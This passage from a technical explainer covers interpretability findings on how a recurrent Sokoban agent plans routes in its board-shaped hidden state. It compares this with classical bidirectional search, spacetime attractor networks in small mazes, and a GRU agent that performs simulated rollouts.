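The network might never reach these hidden states by itself, so the test doesn't show that the agent often takes unnecessarily long routes. Routes normally grow at about the same speed, so the shortest usually connects first, and the agent can favour short routes without comparing their lengths. In the slides, Taufeeque and colleagues call what they found "sort of a value function".

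### Is it search?

In the level with two routes, the network generates, evaluates and chooses among options, as search requires, but only in a limited way. It marks both routes, and competition between the marks removes one route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once. The newer experiment shows that it can briefly hold two complete routes for one box, but not two plans for a whole level.

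The evaluation is the weakest part of the case. The strength of a mark depends on obstacles, the preference for straight lines and which route connected first, and it reflects only indirectly how good the outcome would be. Taufeeque and colleagues still consider the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal. Whether it qualifies depends on how much evaluation the term requires.

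In classical bidirectional search, each side keeps a list of complete board positions, and the two sides meet when the same position appears on both lists. Four boxes can occupy 64 open squares in 635,376 ways, not counting the agent's position. The network avoids listing these positions by drawing each box's route on the same 64 squares and extending many routes at once. However, two routes can each look fine while one box blocks the other, which may help explain why the agent sometimes fails when its boxes' routes depend on each other. Given enough time and memory, a classical search that keeps track of every position will find a solution if one exists. The network has no such guarantee, as its fading marks on large boards show.

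### How much depends on the layout of the hidden state

Because the hidden state has the same layout as the board, a single kernel can extend a downward route anywhere on the board. On an 8 × 8 board, an ordinary recurrent network with one "down" unit per square would have to learn a separate connection for each of the 56 pairs of vertically adjacent squares. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other kinds of network may learn a different algorithm.

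Neuroscientists have shown that an ordinary recurrent network can learn something similar in a very small world. They propose a design called a spacetime attractor, in which each group of units represents one future step and each unit in a group represents a place. Units excite each other if they represent places the agent could visit on consecutive steps, and units for different places at the same step inhibit each other. The network receives the agent's location and the reward available at each place and step, and its activity settles into a pattern that represents a path. After each move, the plan shifts forward by one step.

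The researchers then trained ordinary recurrent networks with 800 units on 4 × 4 mazes, without imposing this structure. When rewards varied by location and step, the trained networks represented future locations in a similar way. The connections between the groups for consecutive steps also closely matched the passages of the maze. A network therefore doesn't need a board-shaped hidden state to build routes from local connections. However, the mazes were small, the plans were only six moves long, and the researchers trained the networks to copy optimal actions, so the result doesn't show that reward alone would teach an ordinary network to do the same in Sokoban.

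The spacetime attractor stores moves by time, while the DRC stores them mainly by place. This difference fits the tasks, because a box route in Sokoban usually remains useful if the agent starts it a few steps late, but a late arrival in the changing mazes can miss the reward. Networks trained on simpler mazes, where the agent only had to reach a fixed or moving goal, did not reliably learn to represent each future step.

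### An agent that pauses to simulate its moves

The DRC plans through its ordinary updates. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) instead gave a 100-unit GRU agent a separate way to plan. The agent must repeatedly reach a hidden goal in a 4 × 4 maze. At each point, it can either move or perform a rollout, which is a simulated sequence of up to eight moves drawn from its own policy.

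To simulate a move, the agent uses a learned world model that predicts its next location and whether it has reached the goal. The network then receives the imagined moves and the predicted outcome as extra input, which changes its hidden state and therefore its next action, without changing its weights. A rollout takes 120 milliseconds of simulated time, compared with 400 for a real move. The trained agents chose a rollout at about 30% of their decisions, and did so more often where human players spent longer thinking.

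Unlike the Sokoban agent, this agent did not learn its planning procedure from reward alone. Jensen and colleagues built in the option of a rollout and trained the agent to predict its environment, but the agent learned when a rollout was worth the time. The rollouts also make decoding results harder to interpret. Immediately after a rollout, a probe might find future moves in the hidden state simply because the network has just received them as input, much as a probe of the small foraging agents could detect the traces supplied to them.
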